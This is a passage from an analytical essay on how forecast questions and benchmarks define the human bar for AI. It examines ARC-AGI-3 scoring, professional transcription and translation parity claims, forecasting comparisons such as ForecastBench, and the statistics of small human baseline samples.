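Suppose the second-best person needs 20 actions to finish a level, the median person needs 30 and an AI needs 40. The same performances give the AI a level score of (20/40)², or 25%, under the old rule and (30/40)², or 56%, under the new one.

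ARC Prize says that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for people and AI alike. This is easy to believe for AI, because the best model at the benchmark's release scored 0.50%, and doubling that adds only half a point. The claim is harder to judge for people, because ARC Prize does not say whose scores it averaged.

The new rule also leaves the baseline alone on levels that few people completed:

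| People who completed the level | Old baseline | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2nd place | 2nd place |
| 3 | 2nd place | 2nd place |
| 4 or 5 | 2nd place | 3rd place |
| 6 | 2nd place | 4th place |
| 10 | 2nd place | 6th place |

Five of the public games had only two or three finishers. If ARC Prize calculated the baselines from those plays, the last and most heavily weighted level in each of those games kept its old baseline. The change helps most on levels that many people completed, which tend to be early levels with small weights.

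The effect may not stay small as AI improves. If a system used 40 actions on every level of a game, and the human figure for each level changed from 20 to 30, its game score would rise by 31 points. A question written in March 2026 about when an AI would score 50% on ARC-AGI-3 became easier to satisfy in April, possibly without its author noticing.

ARC Prize said it dropped the second-best player because of luck. On at least one level, players had no way to judge an early choice that could prevent them from finishing in the fewest possible actions. If one or two people happened to choose well, everyone else, including AI, had to be equally lucky to match them.

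The higher cap dealt with a different complaint. ARC Prize had noticed that a player could beat the baselines by a wide margin and still score below 100% because of one slow level. An invented game with six levels shows how this can happen. The baseline is 50 actions on each level, 300 in all. A player takes 30 actions on each of the first five levels and 100 on the last, 250 in all. With a cap of 100%, the first five levels earn nothing extra for speed, and the last earns a quarter of its weight:

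$$\frac{15 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.25}{21} = 78.6\%$$

With a cap of 115%, the same play scores 89.3%. The player still loses points for the slow last level, but less heavily.

The higher cap also lets an AI score 100% without matching the median baseline on every level. In the invented game, a player who does well enough on the first five levels can take 63 actions on the last, 13 more than the baseline, and still score 100%. In the post announcing the higher cap, ARC Prize says that an AI scoring 100% has matched or beaten the baseline on every level, but that was only guaranteed under the earlier cap of 100%.

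### Which median

The new baseline is the median among people who completed the level, a condition that the natural description "median human" leaves out. If ten people play and four complete the last level, the other six don't affect the baseline, which is the third-best of those four and therefore also the third-best of all ten.

If players who didn't complete a level counted as needing more actions than everyone who did, there would often be no median number of actions to use. In the fifteen public games that most players failed to finish, the median player didn't complete the last level, so any AI that completed it would beat that player, however many actions it took.

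ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states the condition in its analysis but omits it from the summary at the top, which compares OpenAI's model with "the median tested human". A resolver who read only the summary might think that half of all the people tested did worse than the baseline, when on hard levels the share could be four-fifths.

Other benchmarks use a median that includes everyone. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for AI systems that play such games, compares its results with people's on several benchmarks. Its human reference for ARC-AGI-3 is the median of those who completed each level, while for AI GameStore, a different set of games, it is the median score of all participants who played the game. A question that set its bar at "the median human" would therefore be much stricter on the first benchmark than on the second.

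### A panel or a person

The main objection to the second view is that no person has met its bar. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues this about ARC-AGI-2, where "100%" meant that two people had solved each task and no known individual had solved them all. No participant in the ARC-AGI-3 study had the chance to meet the bar, because each got through about nine of the benchmark's 135 games in a session. Its 100% combines the successes of several hundred people, and a single AI has to match them all. One critic of the ARC-AGI-2 figure suggested that a fair comparison would also pool the AI systems and credit AI with every puzzle that any of them had solved.

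How much better the panel does than a single person depends on whether the same people succeed at every game. If success at one game were unrelated to success at another, the solve rates in ARC Prize's table imply that about one person in five billion would finish all 25 public games. If everyone who finished the hardest game could also finish all the others, the figure would be as high as two in fourteen, or 14%. The true figure is somewhere in between, but we can't calculate it from the table, which lists results by game and not by person. Even at 14%, a person who finished every game would be unusual.

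The same table gives a rough idea of how an average participant would score under ARC Prize's own formula. Five of the public games had exactly ten plays, and for these the table lists how many levels each person completed. If everyone had used few enough actions to get full marks for every level they completed, their average game score would range from 44% on the hardest of the five to 100% on the easiest, with a mean of 67%. Real scores must be lower on average, because many people who completed a level took more actions than the baseline. An AI that scored 60% on these five games might therefore match or beat the average participant, yet it would look 40 points short of human performance.

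Chollet replied to critics that the participants were not an elite. He said many were unemployed or underemployed, whereas other AI benchmarks often use people with doctorates as their human baseline. He also said that two to eight of the ten people who saw each game finished it, usually five or more. He thought most users of the forum where he was replying would easily beat the second-best player, who took far more actions than a perfect first run would need. The table that ARC Prize published later is mostly consistent with his account of the number of finishers, since 16 of the 25 public games had at least five.

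ARC Prize's restated claim is only that each game was beaten by at least two people "out of a small uncontrolled panel of around ten members of the general public". On this reading, 100% means that each game is within reach of some ordinary people, even if no individual scored 100%.

That answers the charge that ARC Prize compared AI with experts or invented a superhuman person. It doesn't fully support the argument that an AI which fails a game lacks something people have. Twelve of the fourteen people who tried bp35 didn't finish it either. If failing shows that an AI lacks an ability, it should show the same about them, and ARC Prize doesn't think those twelve lack general intelligence. The argument works only if the AI fails in a pattern that ordinary people don't show, such as failing nearly every game or always failing games of one kind.

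AI systems did show such a pattern when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Every model scored 0.50% or below and people finished 42% of their plays, so the choice of human figure made no difference. The objection matters once AI scores fall between the average person's and 100%. GPT-6 Astra's two results of September 2026, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, show how quickly that can happen.

The second view therefore sets the wrong bar for a question about "the average human". It suits the question of whether there are still tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't. For that question, it has a practical advantage over Benx's markets, which had no data on what most people could solve. A question writer can ask when one AI system will finish every game in a named set that at least two of ten first-time players finished. Requiring six of the ten players instead of two would bring the bar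 closer to what most people can do, and would remove more than half of the public games.

A single person's score on the whole set would be easier to explain than a panel's, but ARC Prize could not easily have measured one. At nine games per session, one person would need about six sessions to play the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. By the last session, they would have played dozens of similar games and would no longer be a beginner. Testers can avoid this problem with an AI by clearing its memory before each game.

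## Third view: the bar is a person who is practised at the task

The third view is that an AI is better than a human at a skilled task when it outperforms someone practised at it. Beginners are the right comparison for unfamiliar games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but not for transcribing speech, translating or forecasting, because the people we rely on for that work have usually done it for years.

The case is clearest for tasks that beginners can't do at all. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a speech recognizer for one Czech speaker whose impaired speech is very hard to follow. Eight Czech speakers who did not know this person transcribed 25 utterances. Their average character error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text) was 1.182. A blank transcript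 would score exactly 1, so a program that writes nothing is better than the average untrained human at this task.

Four of the speaker's assistants also took the test. They averaged 0.708, and the best scored 0.423, significantly better than the AI system. That assistant already had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say, and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face. Anyone deciding whether the software could stand in for an assistant would want to compare it with the assistants, and would learn almost nothing from the eight strangers' scores.

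The same goes for paid work. A broadcaster thinking of replacing its transcribers with software needs to know how the software compares with transcribers it could hire. Scores from the general public don't help, because most people have never tried the job.

### Amateurs, professionals and crowds

"Practised" still leaves a wide choice. The bar could be an amateur with some experience, the median person who does the task for a living, or one of the best in the world. It could also be a crowd's combined answer.

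The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when AI will reach various milestones, and its questions use several of these bars. For folding laundry, the AI has to be as good and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, who folds clothes every day, so a robot could fold better than nearly everyone does at home and still fall short. For translation, the comparison is with someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, so a system could meet the bar and still be of little use to a publisher.

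### Two measurements of professional transcribers

In speech recognition, two companies measured professionals on the same recordings and disagreed about whether AI had caught up. Both used the word error rate (WER), which compares a transcript with a reference transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{S + D + C}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $C$ the number of correct ones. If someone says "the train leaves at nine" and the transcript is "the train leaves at five today", it has one wrong word and one extra word, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%.

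*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) claimed that a Microsoft system had matched professional transcribers on two sets of recorded phone calls. In the Switchboard set, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives chat freely. The Microsoft team measured the human error rate itself because the only source for the long-cited figure of 4% was a "personal communication". Microsoft sent recordings every week to a transcription company, where one person typed and a second corrected. The team included the test calls in one week's recordings without identifying them. The transcribers' word error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the system.

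The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so the machine's lead there is roughly 21 words. Two members of the project later reported that the difference wasn't statistically significant (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*). "Parity" is a fair description of this result if 5.9% and 11.3% were the right error rates for people.

In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM doubted that they were. They had three experienced transcribers work through the same calls independently, and a fourth, more senior one check the results. The first three each spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings, or about 44 to 52 hours for 3.7 hours of calls.

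| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's median transcriber, unchecked | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| IBM's median transcriber, checked | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| IBM's best transcriber, checked | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system had a lower error rate than Microsoft's human figure on both test sets, so by Microsoft's standard IBM could have claimed to beat professionals. Saon and colleagues instead compared the system with their best transcriber and concluded that no system had reached human parity. If the bar were the median transcriber working unchecked, IBM's system would win on Switchboard and lose on CallHome, and Microsoft's would lose on both.

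The human figures for CallHome are much further apart than those for Switchboard. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that this is because IBM's transcribers could listen to the entire conversation. Microsoft's had received short segments from one side of the call, which gave them the same input as the machine but less context than a transcriber would normally have. The errors partly fit this explanation. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times in CallHome, and IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times.

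IBM's figure has its own bias, because the team picked the best transcriber after seeing everyone's results on the test. Stolcke and Droppo also point out that the human score would probably improve with more transcribers, or if the transcribers could confer, and they ask "where to draw the line on human effort". There may not have been much room for improvement on Switchboard, though, because people also wrote the reference transcripts, and on similar calls even very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words.

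Saon and colleagues also complained that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data. If the machines had learned those voices, their scores would be too good. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on the other four speakers. The Microsoft system had a higher WER on them (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%). The four were probably harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to be sure.

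For a question about "a professional transcriber", IBM's median of 5.7% seems the most natural of these bars because it describes one ordinary professional working alone, although it is based on only three people. The best transcriber's checked result would suit a question about whether AI had reached the limit of what people can do.

### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

The parity claim held only for a particular kind of recording. In *Is AI at human parity yet?* (2022), Ian Beaver collected results showing that commercial services had word error rates of 10% to 14% on YouTube clips and 32% to 59% with non-native speakers. He adds that Microsoft's speech group had openly said parity on one benchmark did not mean parity everywhere.

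By 2026, the best systems had beaten ordinary listeners in several tests. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, had 20 people from varied backgrounds transcribe short English recordings, which they could pause and replay. On clean audio, the listeners got 95.1% of words right and a large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, got 98.1%. With background noise, the listeners fell to 85.6% and Whisper to 94.1%. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports a similar result from 2024, in which another large version of Whisper beat native British listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they tied.

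In the first of these tests, Whisper sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and in the worst case it made more than 21 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues counted any such transcript as 0% correct so that it wouldn't swamp the average. That is sensible for their purpose, but the average then understates these failures, and an employer might well prefer a transcriber who makes more small mistakes but never repeats itself like this.

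As far as the descriptions show, none of these listeners transcribed for a living, so the results are more relevant to the first view than the third. The machines look weaker when compared with careful transcribers. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a WER of 5.14% for an automated system measured against a human transcript, about twice the 2.57% difference between two people who transcribed the same clip independently.

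Results on unusual speech vary. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems did about as well as native Dutch listeners on recordings of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people who listened for licence-plate numbers in damaged radio audio beat Google's recognizer throughout. A recognizer based on Whisper beat the people only when the audio used one type of coding and the bursts of errors were short.

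No one knows whether AI transcribes meetings better than a professional. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports that seven current systems had a high WER, between 30% and 39%, on its cleanest meeting audio, mostly because they left words out. But the results include no human figure, and the CallHome dispute shows how badly people can do in difficult conditions. To resolve a forecast question on this, someone would need to pay professionals to transcribe the same meetings.

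Old figures for human error also stay in use for years. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) says that human error can be as low as 5.8%, eight years after IBM's best transcriber achieved 5.1%. A resolver who looks up "the human error rate" might find either number.

### Who judges a translation

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system was level with professional translators and significantly better than non-professionals recruited online. Even if every measurement was correct, whether the system was better than a human depends on which group it is compared with.

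A sentence has many good translations, so counting departures from a reference doesn't work as well as it does for speech. People have to judge the quality, and a finding of parity means that the judges showed no reliable preference. Poor judges make that more likely. Suppose the human version is always slightly better, and a judge notices this with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random. The judge then prefers the human version with probability

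$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

A judge who notices one time in ten prefers the human version 55% of the time, and one who notices four times in ten prefers it 70% of the time. To put that preference two standard errors above 50%, a study needs roughly $4/q^2$ judgements, where $q$ is the fraction of the time the judge notices. That is 400 judgements with the first judge and 25 with the second. A study with 100 judgements would probably find parity with the first kind of judge and a clear human win with the second.

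Two reassessments from later in 2018 suggest that something like this had happened. Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations of the same news, both as single sentences and as whole articles. The translators preferred the human translations more strongly when they compared whole articles. A reader who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that a name changes halfway through an article, or that "she" now refers to the wrong person.

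Antonio Toral and colleagues compared professional translators with non-experts as judges. The professionals agreed with one another more often and were better at telling human translations from machine output. The test included some Chinese texts that had been translated from English. When Toral's team looked only at texts first written in Chinese, they found evidence that the machine had not reached parity.

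A question that sets its bar at a professional translator therefore also has to specify the judges. If ordinary readers judge the translations, the system only has to avoid mistakes they notice. That may be enough for a casual user, but few people would describe it as matching a professional.

### Why a crowd of forecasters is hard to beat

Forecasting needs no judges, since forecasts can be checked against what happened, but the choice of human comparison matters even more. The comparison could be with the general public, the median user of a forecasting site, paid professionals, superforecasters (people with top track records) or the combined forecast of a crowd.

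Combining forecasts helps for a mathematical reason. Suppose $n$ people give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for one event, with mean $\bar{p}$, and $o$ is again 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Then

$$(\bar{p} - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the Brier score of the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the average of the individual Brier scores, and the second measures how much the forecasters disagree. Lower Brier scores are better, so whenever the forecasters disagree, the averaged forecast scores better than they do on average.

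If five people say 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.11. Their mean forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. An AI that said 68% would score about 0.102, better than the forecasters' average score but worse than the crowd's. As with ARC-AGI-3's panel, a single AI has to match what many people achieve together, although here the crowd gives one answer to each question.

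### The "superhuman" claims of 2024

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced an AI forecaster called FiveThirtyNine under the title *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), FiveThirtyNine's makers reported 87.7% accuracy on Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd.

For the test, FiveThirtyNine was supposed to have no information from after October 2023, so that questions about later events would be real forecasts. But critics soon found that the underlying model seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023. On a different set of questions, all about events after that month, FiveThirtyNine did substantially worse than the Metaculus average.

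FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, examined this claim and three others in a post called *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting*. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, some researchers had overlooked the possibility that their models already had access to the answers, and others had defined "above human level" so that mediocre systems qualified. FutureSearch accepted that AI could be "better than average, or even experienced, human forecasters", but thought it very unlikely that any AI system yet came close to the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters or to the crowd.

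FutureSearch was therefore objecting partly to the word "superhuman". By its own account, a question about the average forecaster could already have resolved Yes in 2024, but one about the crowd could not.

Metaculus tried to avoid leaked answers by running a tournament on events that had not happened yet. It paid ten professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions as the bots, and neither side could see the other's forecasts. The human bar was the median of the ten forecasts, so it too was set by a small crowd.

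Interim results from that September show that a narrow lead can mean little. Two bots were ahead of the professionals, but neither lead was statistically significant, and eight bots were significantly behind. The bot with the biggest lead over the professionals ranked 40th on the bots' own leaderboard, partly because it had given "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award that "Rockstar" then won. The professionals hadn't answered that question. Metaculus attributed the difference in rank largely to noise. That bot's lead would still have been enough, at that moment, for a Yes resolution to a forecast question that asked only whether "a bot" was ahead of the professionals.

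### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

By 2026, the argument had shifted to superforecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with both superforecasters and the general public. According to Epoch AI, perfect forecasts score 100% on ForecastBench's scale and an uninformed guess scores 50%. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the rest from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics.

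In July 2026, FRI reported that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It also named an AI system, Cassi, that had moved ahead of them on the market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructs how ForecastBench calculates those scores. For each question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If $d$ is the average difference and $C$ is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, the published score is

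$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C + d}\right)$$

A negative $d$ means that the forecaster did better than the market. Forecasters see a market price in the question, taken ten days before their forecast is due, so they can also just copy it. On 11 August 2026, $C$ was 0.0769 and the scores on market questions were:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Median forecast of the superforecasters | 75.6 |
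| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| FRI's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| FRI's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |

Cassi's lead is small. FRI calculates that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a lead at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. FRI describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The superforecasters' score is the median of 39 people's forecasts, so it is another crowd score. A typical superforecaster working alone would presumably do somewhat worse, because averaging helps. If Cassi matches the group's score, it is probably better than most of the group's members. So a question about "the median superforecaster" could resolve differently from one about "the superforecaster median".

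The bottom rows of the table complicate the claim that AI can forecast as well as experts. FRI's baseline models were close to guessing when they weren't given a market price, and when they were given one, they did worse than if they had copied it. Cassi is much better than these models, and the superforecasters also saw market prices (one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right). But when everyone starts from the market price, the comparison measures how well each side improves on it, which is a narrower skill than forecasting from scratch.

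### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human scores come from a single round, in which the 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts on 21 July 2024. The company thinks it unfair to compare those forecasts with the forecasts of machines that have kept improving since then. It also noted that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, which suggests that the model might mostly have been copying them.

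The age of the human forecasts isn't a serious fault by itself. If people forecast about as well in 2026 as in 2024, an AI that beats their old score is now better than they are. The weakness is that the superforecasters and the AI systems answered entirely different market questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' questions have resolved, while AI systems have answered up to 3,076. The two groups can be compared only by how each did against the market, so the comparison could mislead if markets became easier or harder to beat in the meantime.

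Dominus tested for one such bias, a different mix of easy and hard questions, and found it made almost no difference. That doesn't rule out other changes in the markets over two years. FRI has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a better answer.

The published score had already caused another problem for people writing forecast questions. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because a harder pool of questions raised $C$. Suppose a writer had asked in April whether any AI would beat the superforecasters on market questions by September. Cassi's 76.6 fell short if the criteria named 80.3, but if they used the superforecasters' current leaderboard score, Cassi had passed it by the end of June.

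The market price is an easier bar than the superforecasters, yet most entries on ForecastBench fall short of it. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, which is needed because a few would otherwise look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters do beat the market if each is tested alone, and Dominus considers testing them alone fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reason is unconvincing for Cassi, since FRI singled it out for its high position on the same leaderboard.

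### When the wording says only "average human"

Superforecasters and people who use Metaculus in their spare time are not average humans, because most people have never made a probability forecast that was scored. The "median forecaster" on such a site is already a practised amateur, so a resolver who treated that person as the average human would set a higher bar than the question's wording requires.

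The third view therefore works best when the question writer names the occupation, as in "better than the median professional transcriber". A resolver who interprets "the average human" as a professional changes the question after people have forecast on it.

Naming the occupation leaves open whether the person may use AI, a problem that grows with time. Practised people use the best tools they can get, and those now include AI. A translator may start from a machine's draft, and a superforecaster in a new round may ask a model for its estimate before giving one. If the rules allow this, the AI has to beat a person who already has its help. If they forbid it, the AI is compared with a professional working in a way that few may still work by the time the question closes.

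## How many people were tested, and who they were

Each of the three views defines which people an AI has to beat, but not how well those people do. Testers have to estimate that from the people who take the test, so the human bar has a margin of error. The margin depends on how many people they test, and the bar can also shift with how testers recruit, pay and supervise participants.

### The margin around a human score

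Suppose nine people take a test. They average 84%, and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, which means roughly that a typical score is 12 points from the average. Nine other people would probably have produced a different average. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the average of the whole population. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. The interval is

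$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the sample mean, $s$ the sample standard deviation, $n$ the number of people, and $t$ a multiplier that falls towards 1.96 as the sample grows. For nine people, $t$ is 2.31 and the interval is about 75% to 93%. For 100 people with the same mean and spread, the interval is about 82% to 86%.

An AI that scores 88% is inside the interval for nine people but above the interval for 100. If its score is exact, testing 100 people is enough to show that it beats the average person, but testing nine isn't.

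But the AI's score is an estimate too, if the test's items stand for a larger supply of similar ones. On 200 items, its 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{200}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

The margin for 100 people is 2.4 points. Combined with the AI's margin of 4.5 points, it gives $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 4.5^2}$, or 5.1 points, which is more than the AI's lead of 4. If the people and the AI attempt the same items, 5.1 is somewhat too wide, because an easy batch raises both scores. If the question is only about these 200 items, rather than a skill such as reading clocks, the AI's margin can be left out, apart from any variation between runs.

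This formula fails for scores near 100%. An AI that answered 20 out of 20 items correctly would have a margin of zero, even though 20 items can't prove that it never makes mistakes. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tests AI models on eye-test symbols, uses Wilson intervals instead. These are more reliable for small samples and stay between 0% and 100%. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

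### Why more items cannot replace more people

If the nine people answered 200 items each, they gave 1,800 answers, but each person's answers are not independent of one another. Someone who has poor eyesight or has misunderstood the instructions will get many items wrong for the same reason, so their second hundred answers mostly repeat what the first hundred showed. Treating all 1,800 answers as independent would wrongly reduce the margin from 9.2 points to 1.7.

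The standard error, the quantity $s/\sqrt{n}$ in the first formula, has two sources:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items per person, $\sigma_b$ measures how much people differ in ability, and $\sigma_w$ measures how much one person's results vary from item to item. Testing more people shrinks both terms, while giving each person more items shrinks only the second. In the example, nearly all of the 12-point spread comes from differences between people. If the nine people answered an unlimited number of items, the standard error would fall only from 4.0 points to 3.9. Doubling the number of people would reduce it to 2.8.

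In fact, 84 people who each answered a single random item would estimate the average as precisely as these nine do with 1,800 answers.

Advice to add items can therefore mislead if it comes from a different kind of study. Korn and Welty, in Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), compare asking 1,000 people to try one meal each at a restaurant with asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals. They find that adding items helps more than adding raters per item when researchers only want to know whether a model matches the majority's opinion. But the first plan also uses fifty times as many people. Korn and Welty mainly study subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic. They find that one to five raters per item is often too few to capture the range of opinion, and that more than ten may be necessary.

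Some studies cannot establish how many people they tested. *Think Fast* (2026) reports 733 human attempts at problems from 12 families of benchmarks, with a success rate of 67.5%. The data contain 31 participation records, but these come from two sources with no shared identifier, so the number of distinct people is unknown. This matters less for the study's own purpose, which was to measure how long people take on the problems they solve, but anyone using the 67.5% as a human bar could not calculate its margin of error.

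### How researchers choose a sample size

Researchers can work out how many people they need before they start. A power analysis calculates the sample size that gives a study a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a difference of a given size. If the AI's score is treated as exact, the approximate number of people is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the difference to be detected. (The 2.8 is 1.96, for the 95% interval, plus 0.84, for the 80% chance.) With a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a 4-point lead takes just over 70 people. For a 20-point lead the formula gives about three, which is too low because the approximation is poor for tiny samples. The exact answer is five or six.

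Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers from computational linguistics conferences and found none that used a power analysis to choose its sample size. 23% of the papers didn't report how many people took part, and the median among the rest was three. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence. These papers asked people to rate text written by AI, so the figures don't describe human baselines directly, but the same field produces many such baselines. The count was also generous, since a paper got credit for reporting anything on a point, however inadequate.

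The main review of human baselines is *Position* by Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), which argues that testers need to be more rigorous and more open about their methods. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report a baseline, then condensed the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published human baselines. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that most comparisons between people and AI "aren't very trustworthy". For example, many studies test too few people, and others in effect set people and AI different tasks.

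The second fault can be hard to spot, because the two tasks may have the same name. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found it in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tests on which AI systems had overtaken the human scores. On BoolQ, one of the ten, AI systems answered the whole test set, while people answered a random 100 questions, about 3% of it. The people scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. The choice of those 100 questions alone gives the human score a margin of error of about six points, so the AI lead might disappear if people answered the rest.

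McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for AI companies' tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They note that a company can claim a score "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. Under their standard, a report with a human baseline has to describe the people and how the testers recruited them and got them to perform, give their results, and explain how their test differed from the AI's. Someone writing a forecast question could use this list to check a published baseline before naming it in the resolution criteria.

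### The people behind ImageNet's human error rate

One of the best-known human baselines in AI came from a single person. In the ImageNet challenge, a system makes five guesses about each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong. Andrej Karpathy wrote a labelling program so that people could take the same test. He puts the best annotators' error at about 5.1% "after a lot of training", compared with 6.7% for GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 system.

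According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the 5.1% error came from one annotator, A1, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator, A2, practised on 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of about 12.0%. The gap may come from practice, talent or patience, but two people aren't enough to tell. If they were a random sample of the population, the 95% interval for the average person's error would run from below zero to above 50%.

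The two annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and GoogLeNet's error on these was 4.9%.

| | Images wrong, out of 204 |
|---|---|
| A2 | 24 |
| A1 | 11 |
| GoogLeNet | about 10 |
| A1 and A2 both wrong | 5 |

On these images, GoogLeNet did far better than A2 and beat A1 by one image, a lead that could easily be luck. It did worse than a hypothetical "optimistic" person who gets an image right whenever either volunteer annotator does.

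*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) then claimed to be the first published work to beat humans on this test, using A1's 5.1% as the human figure. The paper explains that A1 had trained for the task and had 13 example pictures beside each category name, and it denies that machine vision had overtaken human vision in general. People made mistakes mostly by confusing similar categories (120 are breeds of dog) or by not knowing that a category existed. A1 was a practised person in the sense of the third view, and the average person would presumably have done much worse. If anyone had tested average humans, a forecast question about "the average human" on ImageNet could therefore have resolved Yes before 2015.

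Researchers still rely on single annotators. For *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one volunteer labelled 450 images to check how many labels in two difficult image sets are wrong. Twenty of the images were hidden repeats, which can test the volunteer's consistency but not whether other people would agree. The study estimates that about 36% of the labels in one set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong, or 44% after correcting for the volunteer's own mistakes. A person who named every object correctly would therefore still score badly on ImageNet-Hard.

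### Nine people on SimpleBench, five on ClockBench

SimpleBench is a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems that need only high-school knowledge. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a human baseline of 83.7% from a "small sample of nine participants". According to Epoch AI, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and each model's score is its average over five runs.

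Nine people were enough for the comparison when AI scores were around 40%. A later version of SimpleBench's page lists the AI model Claude Fable at 81.9% and still states that people outperform every model tested. The participants' average is 1.8 points higher than Claude Fable's score, a difference of about four questions. If the nine participants' scores were as spread out as in the invented example, the average person's true score could be anywhere from seven points below Claude Fable's to eleven points above it. Running the model five times doesn't help much, because it reduces the random variation in the model's score on these questions without adding any people.

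A forecast question can avoid the uncertainty by setting the bar at 83.7%. It would then have a definite answer, though only about whether a model had beaten nine particular people. Forecasters might not mind, but readers who saw only the title would think they had learned something about the average human.

ClockBench's human baseline comes from even fewer people. The Decoder reports that Alek Safar, who made the benchmark, tested five people at the launch in September 2025. By September 2026, the leaderboard had grown to 36 models, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max led with 66.7%, and the human baseline was still 90.7%.

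The AI is therefore 24 points behind, and five people are enough to show that it is behind. The 95% interval around their average of 90.7% would include the AI's 66.7% only if their scores had a standard deviation of more than 19 points. This is hardly possible unless one of them did terribly, for example if four people read every clock correctly and the fifth read about 54% correctly.

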